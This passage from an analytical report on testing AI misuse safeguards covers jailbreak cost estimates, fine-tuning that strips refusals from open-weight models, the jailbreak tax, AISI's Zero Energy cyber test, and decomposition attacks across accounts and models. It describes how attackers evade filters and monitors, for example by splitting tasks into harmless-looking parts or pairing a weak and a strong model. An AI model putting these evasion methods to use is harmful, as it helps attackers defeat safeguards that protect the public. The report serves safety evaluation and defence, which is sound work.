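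The redundancy term, R, is hard to justify in a measure of an attacker's cost. Someone who tries candidates at random will find the first one that works just as quickly whether or not the other successful ones resemble it. Redundancy matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop ten similar attacks with one fix. The formula's result is therefore better understood as an index of the model's exposure than as a forecast of what an attacker will spend.

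The choice of measure can also change which problem looks most urgent. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to attack by the average, but the most expensive of its four vulnerable domains by the formula. Timm and colleagues point out that different ways of calculating cost leave the ranking of models unchanged, which is useful to someone choosing between models. But a developer deciding which of Grok's domains to repair first would get opposite answers from the average and the formula.

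The headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap combines the two measures, comparing Grok's average of $58 with a lower limit of about $14,200 that comes from the formula. Using the formula for both gives Grok a median of $164 across the five domains and a gap of about 87-fold. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested. In the report, a jailbreak counts toward that average if it works in just one domain, and neither search found a jailbreak for Grok in biology.

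### What the lower limit means

For every model and domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak, the report gives the same lower bound on the cost of finding one, $14,200. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random candidates works, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of all such candidates work. An attacker would therefore have to try at least about 330 on average to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives the lower bound in dollars.

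That last step should give different limits for different cases, because models differ in price and screening changes the number of attempts. If hardly any candidates pass the screen, an attacker who screens makes about eight attempts per candidate and one who doesn't makes 103, so the limit without screening should be about 13 times higher. The report gives $14,200 for both kinds of attacker and all four models, without explaining why the figures are identical. If that figure is for an attacker who tests every candidate in full, the limit for one who screens should be closer to $1,100.

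Evaluators can rely on the finding that none of the 1,500 candidates worked on Claude or Sol. The $14,200 shouldn't be read as the price of defeating either model's safeguards. It also isn't a minimum that every attacker must pay, although that is the report's wording, because an attacker who would need 330 candidates on average still has about a 9% chance of succeeding within the first 33.

The limit also applies only to the pool that FAR.AI tested, so it is consistent with AISI's success in jailbreaking Sol.

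### Mistakes by the automated judge

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer complied with the request, addressed the attacker's goal and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. To check these scores, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as successes, but it missed 58 of the 246 real successes (23.6%).

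Because the judge misses so many successes, a jailbreak has to work on well over 75% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. If the judge misses the same share of successes for every candidate, one that works on 90% of requests will score about 69% and fail. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. The share must vary somewhat between candidates, because Grok 4.3 did have universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cyber would be, since the judge missed only 11.4% of successes in cyber.

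Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. The miss rates for Gemini and Grok 4.3 were similar, at about 25% and 23%. But the hand-labelled sample contained no confirmed successes against the Anthropic and OpenAI models it included, so the miss rate for those models is unknown. Knowing how many candidates for Claude and Sol reached the final stage and narrowly failed would help show whether this matters.

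Such errors can reverse a comparison when the models are close. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), people labelled answers from two older models and found that one attack had worked 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to one automated judge, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to another. The choice of judge could therefore have determined which model a researcher called safer. The gap between 63 jailbreaks and none on FAR.AI's leaderboard is much harder to explain by judge error, but a modest difference in the cost of attacking two similar models could easily come from the judge.

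FAR.AI did not directly check whether the harmful answers were correct, so the $58 is the cost of getting answers that look specific and usable. An attacker who relied on them might have further costs.

### Adaptive attacks and unpaid labour

FAR.AI tested only static attacks, not adaptive ones. Even the attacks with follow-up messages were static, because the wording of each follow-up was fixed in advance. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the company deliberately did not run the hardest possible test. Timm and colleagues explain that searching against a live model for every candidate attack and request would have been too expensive.

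An attacker with one target doesn't have to pay for such a broad survey. In February 2026, AISI's Davies and colleagues reported an automated attack that got past the biology filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for $330 in queries and on GPT-5 for $210. The attack followed months of research and used accounts exempt from bans.

The leaderboard's prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover charges for using the models but not the work of collecting techniques, writing software, or preparing harmful requests and a way to score the answers. The average cost of random search also excludes the red-teamer's time, although their choices greatly increased the share of candidates that worked.

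Labour could easily make up most of the cost. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to build basic tools and values each hour at $50. The cost of the first jailbreak rises from $58 to $2,058 for Grok and from $278 to $2,278 for Gemini. Jailbreaking Gemini then costs only about 11% more than jailbreaking Grok, instead of almost five times as much. An attacker who downloads someone else's tools may have almost no labour costs, in which case the original gap returns.

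Even with this uncertainty, someone with FAR.AI's tools and a few hundred dollars could probably have jailbroken the tested versions of Grok or Gemini. That is enough to refute a claim that their safeguards would stop an attacker with $20,000 and comparable skill. The prices can't establish that Claude's and Sol's safeguards would stop such an attacker, because the cheapest successful attack may be outside the pool.

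### Whether attacks are getting cheaper

AISI found a 40-fold rise in search time, while Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper relative to defences. Both can be true, because AISI measured only the time an attack takes, not its cost relative to defence.

Safeguards could take longer to break even as each dollar spent on them delays an attacker less. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on safeguards that an expert can break in ten minutes. For its next model, it spends $100 million on safeguards that take the expert seven hours to break. The attack takes 42 times as long, but each dollar of defence delays the expert by less than half as much as before.

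These figures are invented, and the real ones are not public. Timm and colleagues say the most robust safeguards appear to have taken more than a year of repeated work, so defence has probably become more expensive too. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the cost of defence has risen faster than the cost of attack without knowing what developers spend.

The evidence also concerns different attacks. Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on data poisoning, and AISI timed jailbreaks of one pair of models on one subject, so neither finding shows how quickly attacks in general are becoming easier or harder.

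Automation makes a rise in expert hours harder to interpret, because those hours measure the effort of finding a jailbreak by hand. If a team spends months developing a program that finds jailbreaks automatically, the next user may pay only for queries. The first discovery can therefore take more work even as later attacks get cheaper.

Gleave was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending against people who want to use AI to do great harm, according to The Cognitive Revolution, which links his change of view to the rise of reasoning in AI models. His organisation's results give some grounds for optimism, since two companies' models withstood attacks that broke their competitors', but there is little evidence of a trend. The preceding Claude and GPT models had also withstood every candidate attack, so the test couldn't detect any improvement between versions, and Grok improved in one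 domain but not overall.

For a decision about release, the absolute cost of an attack matters more than its ratio to the developer's spending on safeguards. An attacker with $20,000 can't carry out an attack that costs $50,000, whatever the developer spent. The ratio matters more for whether a developer can keep up over several years. If the developer must spend ten times as much on defence each time it doubles the attacker's cost, it will eventually run out of money or decide to stop. A developer could help settle whether defence can keep up by publishing what it spent on safeguards for two successive models and having equally skilled teams attack both with the same budget.

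## Testing the model after cheap modification

The attacks covered so far leave the model as the developer built it. An attacker can also retrain the model or give it better tools to get help that the released version would not have given. OpenAI measured the difference before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. On a biology test with long written answers, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, a near-final version of the same model outscored human experts (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

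That score of zero measured the model's willingness to answer, not its ability. Weak prompts and missing tools can also hide ability. Fixing either problem costs far less than training a model from scratch, because the developer has already paid for the training.

### Better prompts and more computing time

Some of the cheapest improvements involve no training. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, using ten styles of prompt. One style asked for the answer immediately. Others asked the model to reason first, rule out options or criticise its own draft. The table shows the percentage of questions that Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly without a jailbreak.

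| Test | Immediate answer | Best of the ten prompts | Best prompt, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.1% | 85.9% | 92.4% |
| CloningScenarios (planning genetic work) | 60.6% | 75.8% | 97.0% |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting, text only) | 62.5% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 55.6% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 87.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% |

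On GPQA Diamond, changing the prompt raised Opus's score by 30 percentage points. Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, scored 64.6% on that test with its best prompt, so an evaluator who asked Opus for immediate answers would have rated the larger model below Haiku. The effect was much smaller on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall, because extra reasoning seldom supplies a fact the model doesn't remember.

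Choosing the best of ten prompts on the same questions used to measure the gain exaggerates it slightly, because some prompts do well by luck. The risk is greatest for CloningScenarios, where the published scores are all consistent with a test of only 33 questions, which would make each question worth three points. Luck can't plausibly explain a 30-point gain on GPQA Diamond.

When a model works as an agent, its test results also depend on how much computing it can use. AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations limit this amount, and that raising the limit changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. An agent that fails when it reaches the limit might have succeeded with a higher one.

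More computing power doesn't always improve a model's results. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but this didn't help. Evaluators can't know in advance which methods will work on a new model, so they have to try several and report the highest score along with the methods that failed.

### Removing refusals by further training

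*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, usually on far less data than the developer used to build it. Wallace and colleagues cite research going back to 2023 that used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from open-weight models. People have since published "uncensored" versions of many of these models, so an attacker may not have to do the training.

A closed model has the same weakness if its developer lets customers fine-tune it through a hosted service. *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a paper from FAR.AI, describes models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that gave detailed, high-quality answers to harmful requests after such fine-tuning. The developer of a hosted model can inspect the training data, refuse the job or withdraw the service, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things after release. Testing the refusals of the released open-weight version only shows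 how it responds to users who don't modify it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways someone could feasibly modify the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, the company therefore trained the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and kept the results private.

Wallace and colleagues imagined a much richer attacker than the criminal group with $20,000 in the earlier example. This attacker was a technically expert team that could gather specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own software for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the tendencies that led to high-scoring answers.

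OpenAI easily removed the model's refusals. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost 0%, and with slight adjustments to the training settings the model kept its scores on general tests. OpenAI then tried to make the model more capable. For biology, it added specialist data and practice with a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking puzzles from competitions.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3, one of its closed models, that also answered every request. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model that also had a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors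 in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data for that skill. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. An internal advisory group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was below the threshold in both fields, and OpenAI released the model.

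This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because few attackers have OpenAI's training software or a million dollars to spend on computing. Still, OpenAI chose the training methods and judged the result, although SecureBio's tests gave some outside evidence. OpenAI also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous compared with them than it would have if they had all received the same training.

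A more serious problem is that the finding can become outdated. A released model's parameters stay the same, but training methods and data improve, and newer models can help improve an older one. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* summarises an experiment in which researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model whose refusals had been removed, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions. This closed about 39% of the gap between Llama and a jailbroken Claude on eight chemical weapons tasks. The maximum capability that OpenAI found for gpt-oss in August 2025 may therefore be lower than what an attacker could reach today.

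### Testing claims of tamper resistance

A developer may claim that its open-weight model is *tamper-resistant*, meaning that further training will not produce the dangerous ability at a price attackers would pay. Developers can attempt this by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. If the model never learned the material, removing its refusals should not reveal it.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology-related datasets. The reduction made little visible difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a version of o4-mini from which OpenAI had removed the refusals. o4-mini is a closed model with similar general ability, and OpenAI had not reduced its biology data. This is only weak evidence against filtering in general, because a model that sees a fact half as often may still learn it.

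AISI studied more targeted filtering in open-weight protein models, which work with biological molecules instead of ordinary text. In October 2026 it reported that filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A developer that tested the filtered model without retraining it would have missed this weakness.

To test tamper resistance, testers retrain the model as an attacker would, and the result can depend heavily on how they do it. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) reports that open-weight models made unsafe by different methods may differ substantially in ability and behaviour. A model that resists one kind of training may therefore become unsafe under another, so testers need to vary the method, the settings and the amount spent.

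After each attempt, the tester also has to measure what share of harmful requests the model answers and how much of its original ability it keeps, because clumsy training can produce a model that answers everything badly. In this invented example, an attempt succeeds if the model answers at least 90% of harmful requests and keeps at least 90% of its ability.

| Training cost | Settings A | Settings B | Settings C |
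|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | answers 5%, keeps 98% | answers 12%, keeps 97% | answers 95%, keeps 40% |
| $100 | answers 20%, keeps 97% | answers 93%, keeps 94% | answers 97%, keeps 38% |
| $1,000 | answers 92%, keeps 95% | answers 96%, keeps 93% | answers 98%, keeps 35% |

The cheapest successful modification costs $100 and uses settings B. A tester who tried only settings A would report $1,000, making the protection look ten times as strong as it is. Counting answers without checking whether the model was still capable would give a figure of $10, but for a model that had become nearly useless.

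Training results also depend on random choices, such as the order of the examples. If settings B worked in only one of every five attempts, an attacker would spend about $500 on average per success. A tester who tried those settings once would miss the weakness 80% of the time and might report a cost of $1,000. Testers therefore need to try each promising combination several times.

Someone other than the developer should then repeat the test using their own methods. The developer probably designed the protection with particular kinds of training in mind, and a test that uses the same kinds has the weakness of any static test. The published claim should state the cost of the cheapest successful attempt and the most anyone spent on a failed one, as in "withstood $5,000 of training by two outside teams".

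### Whether a jailbroken model is less capable

Retraining is unnecessary if a jailbreak gives the attacker the model's full ability. Some researchers have suggested that it usually doesn't. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the *jailbreak tax* as the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak succeeds:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

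The accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't add to the tax. Answers to genuinely harmful requests are hard to mark, so Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers. They either made models refuse ordinary maths or biology questions, or reworded sums to seem to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They then applied eight jailbreaks.

Some attacks got past the model's refusals but left it almost unable to do arithmetic. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school maths problems. The worst attack reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. The largest loss across all the tests was 92%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% on the reworded sums. Larger versions of Llama kept no more of their accuracy than smaller ones.

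In this study, fine-tuning largely preserved the model's accuracy, and so did a jailbreak that showed the model many examples. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbreak to spoil the help it unlocks. An attacker who notices that one method gives bad answers can switch to another, so the smallest loss of accuracy among the attacks that work matters more than the average loss.

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested newer Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers or Anthropic's bug bounty. They ran the five science tests in the table above, using the prompt style that best suited each jailbreak. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost an average of 7.7%, mostly because it lost about a quarter of its accuracy on CloningScenarios. Its average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%.

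Even if a jailbreak noticeably lowers a model's performance, the attacker may still have a very capable model. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. A developer that would have worried about Sonnet 4.5 with no safeguards has at least as much reason to worry about a jailbroken Opus 4.6.

The two studies disagree about whether the tax is lower for more capable models, perhaps largely because they used different types of attack. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study disguised the request in a code, and stronger models are better at decoding. In a sample of answers that Zhu and colleagues checked, accuracy was strongly correlated with successful decoding (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku could not. The most damaging attacks in the earlier study had another language model rewrite the request. If the rewriting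 loses a detail or obscures the question, a stronger model has less opportunity to recover it. The earlier study's finding about size is therefore a poor guide to how the newest models will respond to other attacks.

The averages in the later study also include many attacks that no longer work. Zhu and colleagues tried the jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests protected by Anthropic's current filters, and most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. AISI's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got through 92% to 100% of the time on the three protected models and reduced their accuracy by less than 5%. Some elaborate codes got through between 52% and 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. An attacker able to run the automated method would have no reason to accept the larger loss.

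Longer tasks are the best remaining argument that jailbreaks substantially reduce a model's performance. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave an agent running on Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks that required tools and several stages of work. Nine jailbreaks lowered its average score by 40%, from 58.6% to about 35%. Individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and nobody had optimised the attacks for this kind of work. The agents also often reverted to plain text, which a real monitor could have caught. But in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on long cybersecurity tasks, a jailbreak found by automated search barely reduced performance when blocking was off, so jailbreaks don't always cause large losses on long tasks.

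Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. That seems right as a starting assumption. A developer that has measured a large loss of capability for a particular model, task and attack can report it, but must also show that no easier attack avoids the loss. Zhu and colleagues tested one family of models on harmless questions, so it remains uncertain how much capability a jailbroken model would lose on real weapons work.

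### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test of what two OpenAI models can do with their cyber safeguards switched off. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing confidential research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without being given a password, a plan or a planted weakness.

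Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it on its first attempt.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
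| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model can do the task reliably, though by the same 95% standard as before, its true success rate could be as low as 78%.

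The costs cover only the use of the model, not the work of setting up the agent or, for a real attacker, finding a way past the safeguards. Comparing $50 with five months of expert labour also exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because building a company network takes a long time even if nobody attacks it.

AISI misconfigured a router, which made the task easier than intended. The models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so in effect they started inside the network, though without login details. The result is therefore evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from within, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

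The simulation left out other obstacles that an attacker might face. Its computers had automatic protection, but no security staff watched for intruders, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences because they worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real employees. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

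Because of other limits, the tests may understate what the models could do. AISI expects that better tools, larger computing budgets or a human guide could improve the models' performance, so it treats the results as a minimum. The NCSC also thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

#### What the result adds to a safeguard test

Zero Energy is relevant to the first step in the argument for release, which concerns what the model could do without safeguards. Jailbreaking Sol would not have given an attacker a model that could complete this test, but jailbreaking GPT-6.2 Astra might. Safeguards of the same strength would therefore leave more risk with Astra than with Sol.

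OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share Astra did not refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. However, OpenAI chose the tests, and attackers can try other methods. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that OpenAI also told the press that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the one AISI tested, and that users must pass a separate check to get its cyber functions.

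Zero Energy can't show whether these protections work, because AISI tested the models without them. Multiplying a refusal rate by a success rate wouldn't show this either, because one refusal might end an attack, or the attacker might just reword the request. The direct test is to rerun the simulation on the public version, with monitoring and account bans active, and give the testers the best jailbreak they can find.

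A longer attack gives a monitoring system more chances to detect it. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer has a 5% chance of detecting and stopping an attack each hour. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would escape detection about 11% of the time. One lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would escape about 45% of the time. A faster model can therefore make the same monitoring less effective.

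The low cost of a run also limits how much a jailbreak tax could protect against misuse. If a jailbreak cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 60%, and a failed run cost as much as a successful one, the average cost of a success would rise from $168 to $280. Even at a 10% success rate, it would be $1,680. An attacker on a computer network can tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. Someone following faulty biological instructions might lose weeks of lab work before noticing the mistake, so the same tax would hinder that person more.

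For an open-weight model, testing without safeguards comes much closer to measuring what an attacker would have. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A simulated attack using 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

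If the four-to-seven-month delay also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* also reports AISI's view that comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. The date is uncertain because AISI warned that the measured delay cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

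## Testing attacks spread over many requests, accounts and models

An attacker may be able to use a strong model's ability without modifying the model or getting past its refusals. The bakery customer who asked about flour one day and sugar the next never sent a request that the chatbot should have refused. In a *decomposition attack*, the attacker likewise divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless, sends them separately and combines the answers. A filter that judges each request alone can't reliably stop this, because ordinary users send the same requests for legitimate reasons.

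Attackers already work this way. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets. A separate program split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

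### What a per-request score leaves out

The numbers in this example are invented. A filter blocks 95% of openly harmful requests but only 3% of fragments. A harmful task needs answers to eight fragments, and the filter's decisions are independent.

| What the tester measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of openly harmful requests blocked | 95% |
| Share blocked in a mixed set of 900 open requests and 100 fragments | 86% |
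| Share of eight-part tasks with at least one fragment blocked | 22% |
| Share of eight-part tasks stopped if the attacker can reword each blocked fragment once | 0.7% |

All eight fragments get through with probability 0.97^8, or 78%, so the filter blocks at least one fragment in 22% of tasks. If the attacker can reword a blocked fragment once, that fragment fails only if the filter blocks it twice, which happens 0.09% of the time. The per-request scores in the first two rows are accurate, but they are almost useless for judging whether the attacker can finish the task.

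The developer could close any account after a single block, which would stop the attacker from rewording the blocked request. But if the filter wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary requests, a customer who sends 200 of them has an 87% chance of losing the account. A useful monitor therefore has to assess a user's requests together.

### Combining models that each pass their tests

An attacker can also divide a task between models. A strong model does the difficult part, which looks harmless, and a weak model with poor safeguards does the easy part that the strong model would refuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on 100 programming questions with three possible security flaws each. The attacker wanted a working program that contained a chosen flaw. The strong model wrote the ordinary program, the weak model inserted the flaw,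 and GPT-4 judged the result.

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time in one step and 3% when it did both steps itself. The two models together succeeded 43% of the time. Llama gained almost nothing from doing both steps alone, so most of the improvement must have come from combining the models. Other pairs gained less; Mixtral 8x7B, for example, went from 25% alone to 31% with Opus. No security specialist checked the programs, so the exact rates depend on GPT-4's judgement.

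Those models are out of date, but Brown and colleagues found a similar effect with newer ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking puzzles on its own. It solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed copies of GPT-5.2, each of which saw only a narrow task that looked like ordinary engineering.

A benchmark with the same lead author, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measures the *misuse uplift* from a strong model:

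uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate with the weak model alone.

Testing these attacks requires questions that weak models get wrong, that well-protected models refuse, and that strong models could answer if they did not refuse. Of 4,800 candidate questions, only 50 in biology passed the filtering. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the best jailbreak. When a weak model split each question into parts and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 45% right, or 51% after further training.

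The uplift is smaller than the jump from 1.3% to 51%, because refusals counted as wrong and the weak model scored about as well as guessing on the multiple-choice questions. If guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, GPT-5 added about 26 percentage points. The answer key is also uncertain, because it relies on agreement among three strong models.

Dividing the questions helped less with models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% correctly when asked directly, 82% when the attacker divided the questions, and 89% under the best jailbreaks. On harmless questions, dividing the task gave worse results than asking directly. Attackers therefore have the most reason to divide a task when a model reliably refuses the whole task, so tests of divided tasks will matter more as refusals improve.

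### Watching a whole account

In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that they would rate a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard, an open-weight filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on fragments. Judging users instead of single requests worked better. A larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when it reviewed each user's 30 most suspicious requests together. An attacker could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless requests.

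Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three ways of giving nine models the same two tasks, each divided into parts. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time with all the parts in one prompt, 26% with the parts spread over one conversation and 37.4% with them spread over separate sessions. An attack counted as successful if it obtained at least half of the items on a checklist, so some successful attackers still lacked important parts. For two of the models, using separate sessions made no meaningful difference.

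Isak and Dressman then compared detectors on 336 user histories. The published percentages are consistent with a test containing 168 successful attacks. Of these, a detector that checked each session alone caught 75, one that examined the 20 most suspicious messages caught 121, and their own system, Magnet, caught 126. Magnet records which components of a known attack each user has obtained and flags users who have obtained enough of them. Its lead of five attacks over the second detector could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet caught 66% of attacks and the second detector caught 43%. But Magnet can only recognise attacks whose components an expert has listed in advance.

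The timing of a flag also matters. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, marked the period in each transcript from an agent's first harmful commitment to its completion of the harmful goal. With false alarms limited to 10%, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of divided tasks, but only 14% to 50% within that period. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The developer would therefore often be acting against a user who had not yet obtained anything harmful. An early flag can still stop an attack, so the lower figures don't mean that most attacks got through.

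Evaluators can also use the ready-made tasks in DecompBench, introduced in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026). These are harmful tasks that divide into harmless, workable steps.

### Accounts that a developer may be unable to link

An attacker can avoid account-level monitoring by opening more accounts. In 2026 tests by Brown and colleagues, a standard monitor caught attacks spread over accounts only about 20% of the time at modest false-alarm rates. They developed an alternative that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model review suspicious groups. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of campaigns while wrongly flagging 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor, tuned to the same false-alarm rate, caught 55%.

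A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, however late. A developer also needs to know how far the attacker got before being caught, and on this measure the new monitor was about 30% faster. Six red-teamers who knew the monitor's design attacked it for two months and sometimes kept it from grouping related requests. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

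*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is much more pessimistic about detecting attackers whose accounts have nothing visible in common. If three accounts each ask for one part of a task, they may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. The company sees the same requests in the same order either way, so no analysis of the requests can distinguish the two cases.

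To stop every attack, the developer must also refuse some harmless users. The study's 91 tasks are made up of 365 different parts, and the developer must block at least one part of each task. If harmless users ask for every part equally often, a developer who blocks 91 parts refuses 91/365, or 25%, of their requests for these parts. A developer willing to refuse only 1% of those requests could block the 91 parts only 4% of the time, so 96% of attacks would succeed.

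Experiments with 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts gave similar results. Among practical methods that stayed within the 1% limit and refused at most 0.5% of unrelated requests, the best let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and all succeeded when the attacker could retry once. A reference system that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without refusing any harmless request, but understanding the requests better could not make up for not knowing who was behind the accounts.

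Sun and colleagues also tried a version of the grouping monitor, but it blocked nothing within their limits. The two studies' results probably differ so much because Sun and colleagues included many harmless requests for exactly the parts the attacker needed, while Brown and colleagues used general coding and web traffic. Neither study establishes how often real customers ask for such parts. A developer could estimate this from its own traffic, and an evaluator should ask for that estimate before relying on either result.

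### Choosing what to test and how to score it

A test of divided tasks should match the way the attacker could spread the work.

| What the tester judges | Suitable measure | What the test can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Share of harmful requests blocked, at a stated rate of wrongly blocked harmless requests | Tasks divided into harmless parts |
| A whole task in one account | Share of tasks stopped before completion, at a stated rate of wrongly flagged users | Tasks divided between accounts |
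| A campaign over linked accounts | Share of campaigns stopped, steps completed before detection, and the price of a fresh account | Accounts with no visible link, and other companies' models |
| The models available to an attacker | Best success rate with the new model minus the best rate without it | Models released later |

For every row after the first, the testers should combine the answers and check whether they complete the task. Otherwise they may count a set of useless fragments as a successful attack. They also need to include harmless users who ask for the same parts, to see how many of these users the monitor wrongly blocks. Sun and colleagues recommend that evaluators report which requests the monitor groups together, what evidence connects them, and how the result changes when attackers can retry or open new accounts.

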